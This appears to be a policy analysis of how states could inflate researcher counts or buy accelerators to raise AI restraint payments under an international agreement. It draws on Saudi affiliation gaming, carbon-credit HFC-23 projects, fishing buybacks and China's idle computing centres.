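A researcher who was born in India, trained in Canada and works in California could appear in three national counts. The table uses invented numbers to show how this affects the ranking of three countries that share 100 researchers.

| | Born there | Trained there | Work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Country Y | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Country Z | 35 | 20 | 25 |

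Country X comes first by birthplace, second by training and last by employer, although nobody has moved between one count and the next.

Abecassis and colleagues combine two of these rules in a figure that makes medium-sized countries look strong. They took the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025, and report that 87 of them come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. An Indian-born researcher at a Californian company counts, and so does a Chinese-born professor in Toronto. The figure does not show how many of the 87 work outside the two leading countries, and in principle all of them could work in the United States.

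The combined rule suits the paper's argument that a joint project could "call home" researchers with ties to its members, but it would be a bad rule for payments. The payer wants to know who could start on a frontier project next month, and that depends mostly on where people work now. Paying by birthplace would reward a state for emigrants who may never return, and the country that employs them would claim them too.

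### What happened when affiliations had a price

Saudi universities have shown that money can raise a count of researchers. The Shanghai Ranking, an influential league table of universities, gives credit for each highly cited researcher. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Saudi universities suffer from purge of list of highly cited researchers*, *Science* reported in 2011 that universities in the country were paying prominent foreign scientists to name them as a second affiliation and visit for a few days each year. *A Note on the Ranking of Saudi Arabian Universities based on highlycited.com* (2014) found that King Abdulaziz University ranked 24th in the world by the number of highly cited researchers who listed it as their first affiliation, but 1st by the number who listed it as their second.

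*Which of the world's institutions employ the most highly cited researchers?* (2014) recommended that the ranking count only primary affiliations. The ranking made that change in 2014, and the universities adapted. According to *The affiliation game of Saudi Arabian higher education & research institutions*, a report by the Barcelona consultancy SIRIS Academic, the number of researchers listing a Saudi institution as a secondary affiliation fell from 129 in 2014 to 10 in 2020, while the number listing one as their primary affiliation rose from 27 in 2014 to 109 in 2022.

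Many of these scientists had not moved. El País (2023) reported that King Saud University had offered the chemist Mira Petrovic €70,000 a year to list it as her main workplace. *University in Saudi Arabia woos top scientists at Dutch universities* (NL Times, 2023) reports that two Dutch professors accepted a similar arrangement, and that the university offered $70,000 a year plus €50,000 in research funding. Damià Barceló listed King Saud University as his primary affiliation from 2016 to 2022 while running a water research institute in Girona, according to *Dozens of the world's most cited scientists* (Ansede, 2024).

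The numbers fell sharply after El País exposed the practice in spring 2023. The table compares the Saudi total with that of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), where far fewer of the listed researchers had a foreign second affiliation. The last two totals are calculated from KAUST's share of the Saudi list, as reported by KAUST (2025) and Arab News' *KAUST tops Saudi universities with 16 researchers* (2026).

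| Clarivate list | All Saudi institutions | KAUST |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 | 15 |
| 2023 | 76 | 18 |
| 2024 | 26 | 14 |
| 2025 | about 27 | 16 |
| 2026 | about 23 | 16 |

The Saudi count fell by 30% in a year, partly because of the exposure and partly because Clarivate was tightening its checks for manipulated citations. Ansede reports that Clarivate excluded 500 scientists in 2022, 1,000 in 2023 and 2,000 in 2024. SIRIS Academic's *A turning point for Saudi Arabian affiliations* found that 52 of the researchers on the 2022 Saudi list were missing from the 2023 list altogether, for reasons it could not determine, and 13 had switched their main affiliation to another country. It found no great wave of resignations, so there is little sign that the people working in Saudi Arabia changed as much as the count did.

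Public data had contained warning signs for years. In 2022, 75% of the highly cited researchers at Saudi institutions had a second affiliation abroad, compared with 0–13% in the other countries that SIRIS Academic examined. SIRIS Academic looked closely at 139 researchers, 42% of whom had listed a Saudi university first from the moment they joined the highly cited list. The pattern was suspicious, but the data could not show whether those researchers really worked at the Saudi universities.

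A restraint payment could make false affiliations far more lucrative than a university ranking does. In the earlier example, a state has half a frontier developer's compute and 2% of its talent. If the developer has 3,000 technical staff, 2% is 60 people, and paying another 60 researchers €70,000 each for a false affiliation would cost €4.2 million a year. Under the weighted product, doubling the talent share would raise the option's value from nothing to about $13 billion, or $640 million a year at 5% interest. The state could even hire 60 real researchers at $10 million a year each just to raise the count and still make a profit.

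Under a restraint payment, the state that employs a researcher would lose money if another state claimed the same person, so it would have good reason to help the payer catch false claims. The University of Córdoba suffered a similar loss when it fell about 150 places in the Shanghai Ranking because one of its chemists, Rafael Luque, had listed King Saud University as his first affiliation. It suspended him without pay for 13 years. This check works only if both states are in the agreement and can compare lists.

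### Researchers who leave

Researchers can move abroad more easily than a shipment of 10,000 accelerators, and when the relevant group is small, a few departures matter a great deal. If a country has 20 of the 150 people in Luan's estimate and a foreign company hires ten of them, the country loses half of its core researchers, but a payment fixed at the base date stays the same.

The agreement would encourage researchers to emigrate, because it would stop them from doing the work they are best at, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some could lose their jobs. If they moved to a country outside the agreement, the payer would be paying one state for talent that had moved to another.

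After the Cold War, governments faced this problem with Soviet weapons scientists. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work, and a 1992 American law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Both measures dealt directly with the scientists, and some of the money for AI talent should probably also go directly to researchers, as salaries for permitted research. Paying a government for each researcher would give it a reason to stop researchers from leaving, perhaps by withholding passports. MIRI's paper already acknowledges that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, and paying them per researcher would make that more tempting.

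### When AI does the research

AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, which weakens the link between the number of researchers a state has and what it can build. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited experts whose median estimates for when this work would be fully automated ranged from 2028 to 2033. Restraint payments agreed now could easily still be running then.

Suppose two states have 60 capable researchers each. The first has enough chips and good enough models for AI agents to do four-fifths of the work, so its 60 people produce as much as 300 would alone. The second has no agents. They would be equal by headcount, although the first has five times the research capacity.

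Small states have the most to gain from this. Semafor reports that G42, the company behind the UAE's AI campus, plans to "recruit" AI agents, and it links the country's interest in automation to its small population. A payer should not count agents as staff, because a developer can start another thousand copies in moments. The agents also run on accelerators already in the baseline, so the state would be paid twice for the same chips.

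Automation may make the few people who still decide what to try more valuable than before, because each of them directs more work. That would be a reason to shrink the talent count to something like Luan's 150 and give the thousands of other technical staff little weight. But outsiders have the least reliable data on those few people. A state's ability to use agents also depends on its access to good models, and a state that rents them from a foreign company could lose that access suddenly.

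## When buying hardware to raise the payment would pay

A state can inflate its count of researchers with false affiliations for a few million dollars. Accelerators cost far more, but the payment formula will probably give them most of the weight, and a state that actually buys them has nothing to hide from inspectors. Buying accelerators to raise the payment is profitable when each additional one adds more to the payment than it costs to own. No published proposal seems to calculate when that happens, so the condition below and most of its numbers are illustrations.

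### The break-even payment

Owning an accelerator for a year costs interest on the purchase price, the chip's loss of value, and power and hosting. Renting it out recovers some of this. Padding therefore pays when

*s* > *f* × *K* + *h* − *R*

Here *s* is the yearly payment that one more accelerator earns, *K* is its price, *f* is the share of the price lost each year to finance and depreciation, *h* is the yearly cost of power and hosting, and *R* is the yearly rental income.

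Suppose an accelerator costs $40,000 and lasts five years. Depreciation is then 20% of the price each year, and 10% interest brings *f* to 30%, or $12,000. Power and hosting add $3,000. An idle chip therefore costs $15,000 a year, and a state would buy one to raise its payment only if the chip added more than that to the payment each year.

If the state rents the chip out for 60% of the year at $2 an hour, it earns 8,760 × 0.6 × 2, or about $10,500. That lowers the net cost, and therefore the threshold, to about $4,500. This lower threshold is the relevant one because the baseline should include chips that are busy serving customers. A payer who considered only idle chips and offered $10,000 per chip would be paying more than twice the amount needed to make padding profitable.

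### Prices in late 2026

Each extra dollar of hourly rent lowers the threshold by about $5,300, and rents have risen. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals were priced at $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). With the other assumptions unchanged, the threshold falls to about $600 at a rent of $2.74 and below zero at $3.53.

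Newer chips earn much more. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the early December rent for Nvidia's B200 at $8.92 an hour on the data company Ornn's index and $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI's cost model for a 100 MW site implies a cost of roughly $55,000 per B200, including its share of servers and networks. The table uses the lower rent and raises power and hosting costs in line with the B200's higher power use.

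| | First example | H100, October | B200, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $40,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| Finance and depreciation (30%) | $12,000 | $12,000 | $16,500 |
| Power and hosting | $3,000 | $3,000 | $4,300 |
| **Threshold if idle** | **$15,000** | **$15,000** | **$20,800** |
| Hourly rent | $2.00 | $2.74 | $6.62 |
| Rent for 60% of the year | $10,500 | $14,400 | $34,800 |
| **Threshold if rented out** | **$4,500** | **$600** | **−$14,000** |

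A negative threshold means the state would make money on the chip even without a restraint payment. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, also puts the time needed to recover the cost of the chips at about nine months, which makes this surprising result more plausible. Nine months of non-stop rental at $8.92 an hour would bring in about $59,000.

States that have not bought B200s at these prices presumably cannot get them, cannot power them or do not expect the rents to last. There is some reason to doubt that the rents will last. While the indexes were rising, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. If the B200's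 rent fell to $3, the threshold would rise back to about $5,000.

The 30% for finance and depreciation is also uncertain. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that most of the debt of the cloud company CoreWeave costs 7% a year, but buyers of its newer bonds want 15–16%. For depreciation, Epoch assumes a lifetime of three to six years. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that older chips stay useful longer than accountants assume, because they can run open models cheaply.

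For an H100 at $2.74 an hour, the threshold is about $7,900 with 15% interest and a three-year life, and about −$1,900 with 7% interest and a six-year life. A payer would not know which figure applied to a particular state. Because governments can often borrow at lower rates than cloud companies, the payer should assume a threshold near the low end.

Many states, however, would earn less than the market rent. Leicht argues that small national clusters are a poor business because the best contracts go to large, reliable suppliers, and because power and regulation cost more in most medium-sized countries. If such a state rented out its H100s for only 30% of the year at $2.74 an hour, its threshold would be about $7,800.

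### One count, ten years of payments

The calculation so far assumes that the payer counts the chips every year. If one year's count instead fixed the payment for ten years, the state would need to own the extra chip only for that year and could then sell it. In the first example, the state would bear the net cost of $4,500 once and collect ten payments, so buying the chip would be profitable if it raised the payment by more than $450 a year.

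Later payments are worth less than immediate ones. At 5% interest, ten yearly payments of $1 are worth $7.72 today, which raises the threshold to about $580. For an idle chip, discounting raises the threshold from $1,500 to about $1,900.

In the earlier example, state B has 5,000 accelerators and buys 15,000 more. Owning the new ones for a year costs B $67 million after rent. If each one adds $1,000 a year to B's payment for ten years, B collects $150 million and comes out $83 million ahead, or $48 million after discounting. If the payer recounted every year, B would lose $52 million a year at the same rate.

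This depends on B finding buyers for 15,000 used chips. If it found none, it could rent them out until they wore out after five years, losing $4,500 a year on each. That comes to $22,500 per chip, or $2,250 for each of the ten payments. The threshold is then five times as high as with a good resale market, but still half as high as with yearly counts.

A fixed baseline removes a state's incentive to build frontier AI before its chips age. But it also cuts the cost of buying hardware just to raise the payment, by up to 90% per dollar of yearly payment, unless the base date falls before anyone knew that chips would earn money.

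### What the formula would pay for one more chip

The threshold is useful only when compared with *s*, which comes from the payment formula. The state in the earlier example had half of a frontier developer's compute and 2% of its talent. Doubling its compute raised the value of its option by $120 billion under the weighted sum and $24 billion under the weighted product. At 5% interest, those gains are worth $6 billion and $1.2 billion a year.

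The payment per chip depends on how many chips the state has to buy to double its compute. Leicht's proposed frontier project needs about 3 million chips, and half of that is 1.5 million. Abecassis and colleagues put the leading cluster of 2026 at $5.7 billion. At $40,000 per accelerator, that is about 142,000 chips, and half of that is 71,000.

| | Frontier needs 3 million chips | Frontier needs 142,000 chips |
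|---|---|---|
| Chips the state must buy | 1.5 million | 71,000 |
| Yearly payment per chip, weighted sum | $4,000 | $84,000 |
| Yearly payment per chip, weighted product | $800 | $17,000 |

With 3 million chips, the payment under either formula is below the $4,500 threshold for yearly counts, though the weighted sum comes close. Both payments exceed the $450 threshold that applies when one count fixes ten years of payments. With 142,000 chips, even an idle accelerator would earn back its cost under either formula, and under the weighted sum it would earn more than five times its cost.

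A payer that sets the scale of the frontier too low therefore accidentally makes padding very attractive. The payer can check for this before making an offer by adding one accelerator to each state's baseline and calculating how much the payment rises.

The table holds *C*, the cost of trying, constant. If the payer instead subtracted the price of every chip a state already owned from *C*, buying a $40,000 accelerator would raise the payment by another $2,000 a year at 5% interest. The payer can avoid this extra reward by including the rental price of all the chips in *C*, whoever owns them.

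### What limits padding

A state that wants to buy chips to raise its payment may not be able to get enough of them. In early September, Ornn's rental price for the H100, a chip from 2022, reached $3.28 an hour after rising 22% in a month. The South Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes the rise to companies that could not buy enough of the newest chips. A shortage of memory chips, which every accelerator needs, would also limit a state's purchases.

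When chipmakers are selling everything they can produce, padding mostly moves chips between countries. States that want to pad bid against each other and against ordinary customers, so the price rises and part of the restraint payment goes to the chipmakers. Higher prices also raise the threshold, which discourages further padding. The world may gain few accelerators in the short run, though high prices give chipmakers a reason to expand production.

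China makes its own chips but is short of them too. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports that China's most advanced production lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for over 4.2 million. The government could direct more of these chips into its baseline, but only by taking them from companies that want to use them.

For most other countries, the decisive limit is an export licence, which the US government can refuse. If the United States is also a payer, no importing state can pad its baseline on a large scale without US consent. This safeguard is strong, but it doesn't cover the chips China produces itself, and American chipmakers profit from every padded order. Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, notes that Nvidia's chief executive has been telling governments since 2024 that every country must own the production of its own intelligence.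 According to CFi.CN, Nvidia has also offered up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers. Given that support, Nvidia would probably also be glad to help a state raise its baseline.

Electricity takes longer to obtain than chips. Data centres in China usually take two to three years to build, according to 郭 (2026) in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱*, a commentary in a Chinese business newspaper, though the fastest, assembled from prefabricated modules, took nine months. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank countries by their appeal for building AI data centres and find that speed matters more than energy prices or taxes. The United States and the UAE come first, largely because their projects move fastest, and Germany has the longest delays.

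If the baseline includes only chips that are running, a state where new grid connections are slow cannot inflate it much if the base date is less than a year or two away. It could still replace ordinary servers in existing buildings with new chips, if the power and cooling were adequate. These limits favor states that already have spare data-centre capacity, and some have a great deal.

### Other reasons to buy

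The condition includes only two returns from a chip, rent and the restraint payment. Governments also want chips for other reasons, and each of these lowers the payment needed to make buying worthwhile.

Leicht lists some reasons a government may want its own chips. It may want to run sensitive AI systems at home, train specialised models for its armed forces, or guard against being cut off by foreign suppliers. A state with enough chips could also sell computing power as oil producers sell oil, and gain some influence over its customers. But most of the national projects Leicht examined were aiming for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, too few for that kind of influence, and had no clear plan for using them. A restraint payment could give these projects the business case they lack.

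Prestige can also motivate purchases. Christoph argues that governments can justify almost any purchase in the name of AI "sovereignty", and that an unused data centre produces little while still running up electricity bills. Under a restraint payment, it would also produce income. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that medium-sized countries consider several strategies for gaining more control over AI, including hedging between suppliers. An inspector could not distinguish a state following that advice from one buying hardware to raise its payment, because both might buy the same chips.

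The chips are also insurance in case the agreement fails. Suppose a state sees a 10% chance that the agreement will collapse in the coming year, and thinks an accelerator it already owned would then be worth $20,000 more to it than the market price, because everyone else would be trying to buy. This adds $2,000 to the expected value of owning each chip, which would cut the yearly threshold in the first example from $4,500 to $2,500. A state that distrusts the agreement therefore has more reason to pad than one that expects it to last.

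These motives make it hard to tell how much of its hardware a state bought to raise the payment. At late-2026 rental prices, a government that can get B200s would want them anyway. The payer would then waste money rewarding purchases it did not cause, while also encouraging others that needed only a small extra incentive.

### Why an empty boast does less harm

If a minister announces 20,000 AI chips but buys none, only the payer's beliefs change. If the payer checks and refuses to pay, both sides are back where they started. But if state B really buys 15,000 chips to add to its 5,000, refusing to pay leaves B with 20,000 chips and no agreement.

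Those chips would speed up large training runs. By MIRI's figures, 5,000 H100-equivalents would take about two and a half days to reach the training limit in its draft treaty, and 20,000 would take about 14 hours. A run a hundred times that limit would take about two months instead of eight, so inspectors would have about six months less to notice it.

Buying chips to raise the payment also makes B's option to build frontier AI more valuable, so B really does need a larger payment to give it up. The payer can't object that the baseline is wrong, even though its own payments led B to become more expensive to restrain.

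Political scientists have studied similar leverage in nuclear politics. In *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe (2023) asks when states that could build nuclear weapons but have not can use that ability to extract concessions from stronger states. Over the past seventy years, some have succeeded and many have failed.

More capacity does not always bring more leverage. New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"* describes a trade-off between threatening to build nuclear weapons and promising not to. A state with too little technology cannot threaten credibly, while one very close to a bomb can, but struggles to convince anybody that it will stop in return for concessions. Volpe finds the best bargaining position in between, around the point where a state can produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. At that point a country may be a few months from a weapon,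 according to an article in War on the Rocks.

Unlike the states in the cases Volpe studied, a state receiving restraint payments does not have to threaten anyone. The formula bases its payment on its capacity, so every added chip earns it more. Volpe's argument suggests that paying more for each added chip is a mistake beyond a certain point. A state with 100,000 accelerators could reach MIRI's training limit in under three hours, so its promise to refrain is worth less to the payer than the same promise from a state that would need weeks. Paying the state with more chips a larger sum makes sense only if the agreement also places those chips under supervision or takes them away.

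The nuclear comparison is imperfect because AI has no known equivalent of fissile material. Producing fissile material is rare and easy to recognise, whereas many companies own thousands of accelerators for ordinary business. A state can therefore approach the AI frontier gradually, without taking any step that would alarm its neighbours the way an enrichment plant would.

### Fishing boats built for the buyback

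Fishing boat buybacks, in which a government buys and retires boats because a fleet is too large, have the same flaw. In *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) show that if fishermen come to expect buybacks, these subsidies will generally harm both the economic performance of the fishery and the conservation of fish.

An expected buyback makes buying a fishing boat less risky. The boat has few other uses, so its owner could be stuck with it when catches fall. Suppose a boat costs $1 million and will earn $800,000 over its working life, after which it is worthless. Without a buyback, it would not be worth buying. But if owners see a 50% chance that the government will pay $500,000 for it at the end, the boat is worth $1.05 million to them, and they buy it. It then catches fish for years before any buyback removes it.

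Like the owners, states need only expect a payment to have a reason to buy extra accelerators. They could start buying as soon as diplomats began to discuss paying by the chip, before any agreement existed to supervise the new hardware. If the talks then failed, the states would still have the chips.

A state can rent out or resell its accelerators more easily than a boat owner can rent out or resell a boat, so a smaller payment is enough to justify buying them. But a restraint payment does not have to recur, whereas fisheries fill up with boats again after a buyback and owners learn to wait for the next one. A payer that could convincingly promise never to open a second round would remove part of the incentive to buy chips to raise the payment.

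Such promises are hard to keep. If several states built up large stocks of chips after the first agreement, the payer would be tempted to buy their restraint too, and those states would know it. Economists call this a time consistency problem, in which the policy that looks best beforehand no longer looks best once others have acted. In *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark, Munro and colleagues conclude that tradable catch quotas cannot be relied on to fully solve the problem in fisheries, and that a combination of fishing rights and taxes may be necessary.

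### China's idle computing centres

China offers some evidence that when officials reward computing capacity itself, the capacity can go unused. Reports in 2025 described little-used new AI data centres. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) cites a Reuters estimate that some facilities used 20–30% of their capacity. It also describes a centre for about 1,000 chips in a western city, where servers filled less than half of the racks and ran at under 30% of capacity. The site cost over 30 million yuan (about $4 million) a year to operate.

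Local governments had encouraged this with construction grants and vouchers for computing power, according to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), and the money attracted investors who did not know the industry. The other Huxiu article explains that local governments had targets for investment, server racks and theoretical computing power. The companies meant to rent the capacity cared about how many hours they could sell and what it cost to run a model. In 2024, China had 458 tenders for AI computing centres, and one county in Shandong alone planned to spend 1.5 billion yuan.

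China still has idle AI computing capacity. By June 2026, it had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Chinese AI centres offered about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 37%. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports that in November an executive at a Shanghai network company said surplus and shortage still existed at the same time.

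Demand depends heavily on the chip. 郭 finds that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are full and have already sold their future capacity, while most of those with lesser-known brands stand idle. Some of the best chips are worth 70% of their original price after five years. The lesser-known brands lack the software that customers need, and moving a model to them is expensive and risky. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, also blames software, along with poor coordination between suppliers and customers.

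The low utilisation figures seem well supported for China's small, subsidised data centres but much less so for the clusters of its big internet companies, so it would be wrong to conclude that most of the country's computing power is idle. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps over 1,000 Chinese data centres with more than 24 GW of capacity and calls the belief that China is empty a lazy assumption. Guancha warns that the industry uses "utilisation" in at least five senses, from the share of racks with servers in them to the share of computing that earns money.

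Subsidies were not the only cause. 郭 points out that many centres were designed for training models just as demand shifted towards running finished ones, which often has to happen close to the customer. Nobody appears to have separated the effect of the subsidies from these other causes. The Chinese case shows that governments will build capacity to meet a numerical target even when few customers want it, but it can't be used to estimate how much capacity a restraint payment would add.

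An executive at Tencent Cloud, quoted by Huxiu, multiplies theoretical computing power by 0.6 for inefficiency and 0.5 for idle time, which leaves 30%. If payments were based on theoretical computing power, a state buying chips to raise its payment would choose whichever offered the most of it per dollar, including chips that hardly anyone can use. Buying such chips would waste the payer's money without bringing the state much closer to frontier AI.

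But idle chips can become useful later. The Chinese government has restricted approvals for large new data centres and is connecting existing ones so that customers can use their spare capacity. About 70% of the country's AI computing power has joined a national network, according to Huxiu. 郭 reports that combining chips from different makers still causes a steep loss of efficiency, so the network is far from being a single cluster. If engineers reduce that loss, hardware that a payer had dismissed as waste could add to a state's ability to train frontier models.

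## What happened when other programmes paid on measured baselines

Some climate, electricity and welfare programmes are closer comparisons for AI restraint payments than China's computing centres, which local governments built to meet investment targets when nobody was paying them for restraint. They are closer because they based payments or rights on a measured baseline that recipients could change. How far recipients changed it depended mostly on how much they earned from an extra unit and how little it cost to produce.

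### Credits for destroying a waste gas

The best-documented case comes from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a carbon market under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Projects in developing countries cut emissions to earn credits, which they sell to polluters in rich countries. Each credit stands for a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide, or of an amount of another gas with the same warming effect.

In the CDM's first decade, about a third of the credits went to a small group of chemical plants that make HCFC-22, a coolant and a raw material for plastics. The process also produces HFC-23, a waste gas that such plants usually released into the air. HFC-23 is such a powerful greenhouse gas that destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that 19 projects had received 540 million credits by July 2015.

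Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to tighten the rules, puts the running cost of destroying HFC-23 at about $0.08 per credit and considers credit prices of $10 to $30. The table shows what this meant for a plant making one tonne of HCFC-22. Its two columns use different waste ratios (the amount of HFC-23 produced per tonne of HCFC-22): 3%, the highest ratio the rules would credit, and 1.1%, the ratio at which one plant ran when it could not earn credits.

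| Per tonne of HCFC-22 | Waste ratio 1.1% | Waste ratio 3% |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced | 11 kg | 30 kg |
| Credits for destroying it | 129 | 351 |
| Value at $10 per credit | $1,290 | $3,510 |
| Running cost of destruction | $10 | $28 |
| Value after China's 65% tax on credits | $450 | $1,230 |

In China, HCFC-22 sold for as little as 8,000 yuan (about $1,150) a tonne in 2008. At that price and a 3% ratio of waste to product, the credits for the waste were worth three times as much as the HCFC-22 before tax, and still slightly more after tax.

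The CDM's board foresaw the problem and limited the credits. Only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 could take part. A plant could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest yearly level in the baseline period. It could claim a waste ratio of 3% or the lowest ratio it had recorded in that period, whichever was lower.

The first rule stopped anyone from earning credits by building a new plant, but the limits on existing plants worked less well. Munnings and colleagues point out that the scheme became public in 2003 while the baseline ran through 2004, so managers had a year or more to raise output or waste, and they cite evidence that some did.

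Plants also changed how they operated after the baseline was fixed. Carbon Market Watch examined 163 monitoring reports from 17 projects. Before the scheme, waste ratios ranged from 1.64% to 5.44% and often changed from year to year. Once credits were available, most plants ran at or just above the highest ratio they could claim. One plant made 15–20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its yearly limit, then cut production or shut down, and restarted on the first day of the next crediting year.

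Two plants reached their limits so early that they could earn nothing for a whole monitoring period, and both then produced much less waste per tonne. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, reports the same pattern. Two plants are a small sample, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for waste to fall just when it stopped earning money.

### Did the baseline overpay?

Munnings and colleagues accept that plants gamed the rules but doubt that the programme overpaid overall. The baseline stayed fixed while HCFC-22 production in developing countries grew quickly. A plant that would have doubled its emissions by 2012 received credits only up to its old limit and had to destroy the rest without payment.

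The middle scenario covers 12 projects from 2006 to 2013. In it, about 5,900 of the 41,500 tonnes of HFC-23 that earned credits were not real reductions, but the plants also destroyed about 5,900 tonnes without credit, so the two almost exactly cancel out. Under other assumptions about growth and gaming, the net effect on emissions ranges from an increase of 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to a decrease of 555 million. The largest decrease assumes fast growth and no gaming.

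That range is too wide to settle the question. The middle scenario uses a growth rate suggested by one expert and assumes that each plant's 2002 emissions are a fair starting point. Managers did not yet know about the scheme in 2002, when the average waste ratio was 3.2%, which supports that assumption. But the two plants that ran more cleanly without credits suggest that ordinary emissions could have been lower.

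The argument matters for AI chips because the world's AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a state growing at that pace padded its chips by 20% just before the base date, it would have reached the padded figure about two months later anyway. Even a padded baseline could therefore be too low, a few years later, to match the value of the option the state gave up. But the extra chips would still exist sooner, and a state with no plans to grow would be overpaid from the start.

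Calel (2011), in a comment also called *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that better baselines cannot fix the incentive. In Calel's model, a developer decides whether to build a polluting plant that is profitable only with credits. The board would prefer that nobody built the plant, and can announce that it will refuse to pay. But once the plant is running, refusing would release the gas into the air, so the board pays. The developer expects this and builds. Repeating the game does not help, because a developer who always builds gets its best result every time.

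A payer would face the same choice once state B had bought its extra accelerators. The CDM's board waited until late 2011, after several years of payments, to cut the credits for HFC-23 by two-thirds. In *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*, the Environmental Investigation Agency criticised the cut as too small to remove the incentive. Calel suggests paying for destroying HFC-23 directly through an international fund. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to pay states the cost of placing chips under supervision, but a state that owns valuable chips might refuse such a small sum.

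HFC-23 is an extreme case because the waste had no other value and plants could make more of it by adjusting their equipment. The credit for destroying it was worth about 125 times the running cost. The highest payment calculated earlier for an extra accelerator, $84,000 a year, was less than six times the cost of owning an idle one. States are therefore likely to respond less strongly than the chemical plants did, but a payment several times the cost is still a strong incentive.

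### Russia removes the limits

Plants in Russia provide better evidence that the limits mattered, because the limits there were removed on a known date. Russia's HFC-23 projects were part of Joint Implementation, a sister scheme to the CDM for industrialised countries. They began with the CDM's limits, but new calculation rules in June 2011 removed the limits retroactively from January 2010.

Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compared the plants' monitoring data before and after the change. *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015), a Stockholm Environment Institute working paper, summarises their results. From the second quarter of 2011, waste gas rose abruptly to levels never seen before and stayed high. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, so higher demand cannot explain it.

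The same thing happened with sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas that the sites also produced. At one site, waste rose from 2% of useful output before credits to 16.9% in 2008–2010, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the Russian plants received 28–33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of those issued for the periods without limits.

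HaloPolymer originally expected 1.5 million credits a year from destroying HFC-23 at its two plants. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that after changes to the company's verification report, HaloPolymer was receiving 4.2 million, and might get 14.5 million a year for 2011 and 2012.

An independent auditor approved the new figures but missed obvious errors, such as periods in which a plant claimed to have burned more HFC-23 than it had produced. The host government could decide whether to ask the scheme's international committee for oversight, and Schneider told *Nature*, in a report reprinted by Scientific American, that only 3% of the credits came from projects that had that oversight. The limits failed after the scheme had started, which is worrying for an agreement on chips. A baseline that was sound when states signed the agreement could become useless if the recipient can later change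 the method and choose who checks it.

### China's refrigerant makers and the Kigali baseline

Some plants in the HFC-23 programme learned about the baseline period when it was already partly over. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, gave companies more than three years' notice before its baseline period began. It limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases used mainly for cooling. NRDC's *China Accepts Kigali Amendment, Will Phase Down HFCs* explains that China's limit depends on its production and use of HFCs in 2020–2022, plus an allowance for its past use of HCFCs, the previous generation of coolants. The limit took effect in 2024 and falls to 90% of the baseline in 2029 and 70% in 2035.

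China gets no money for a higher baseline, but it is allowed to produce more. Producing one extra tonne in each of the three baseline years raises the average by a tonne, which allows China to produce an extra tonne in each of the five years from 2024 to 2028 and an extra 0.9 tonnes in each of the next six. Three extra tonnes in the baseline years therefore allow 10.4 more by the end of 2034.

China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) says that some Chinese producers hurried to build factories before the baseline period to compete for larger quotas later. It reports that yearly capacity grew by 80,000 tonnes for R32, 60,000 tonnes for R125 and 30,000 tonnes for R134a, three common HFCs. The companies had a precedent, since prices had risen sharply when quotas restricted the previous generation of coolants.

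The Chinese government later tried to stop the expansion. It banned new production capacity for five HFCs from 1 January 2022, with a year of the baseline period left, according to IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs*. The ban exempted projects that had already reached a certain stage of environmental approval. Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* notes that China acted two years before the treaty required a freeze.

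It is much less clear how far this race raised the baseline. VASA's *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total* reports that China can still increase its HFC consumption by up to 15%. Climate Control News' *HFC emissions still rising* puts consumption in 2023 at the equivalent of 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the 15% is measured from that figure, the limit is about 885 million tonnes.

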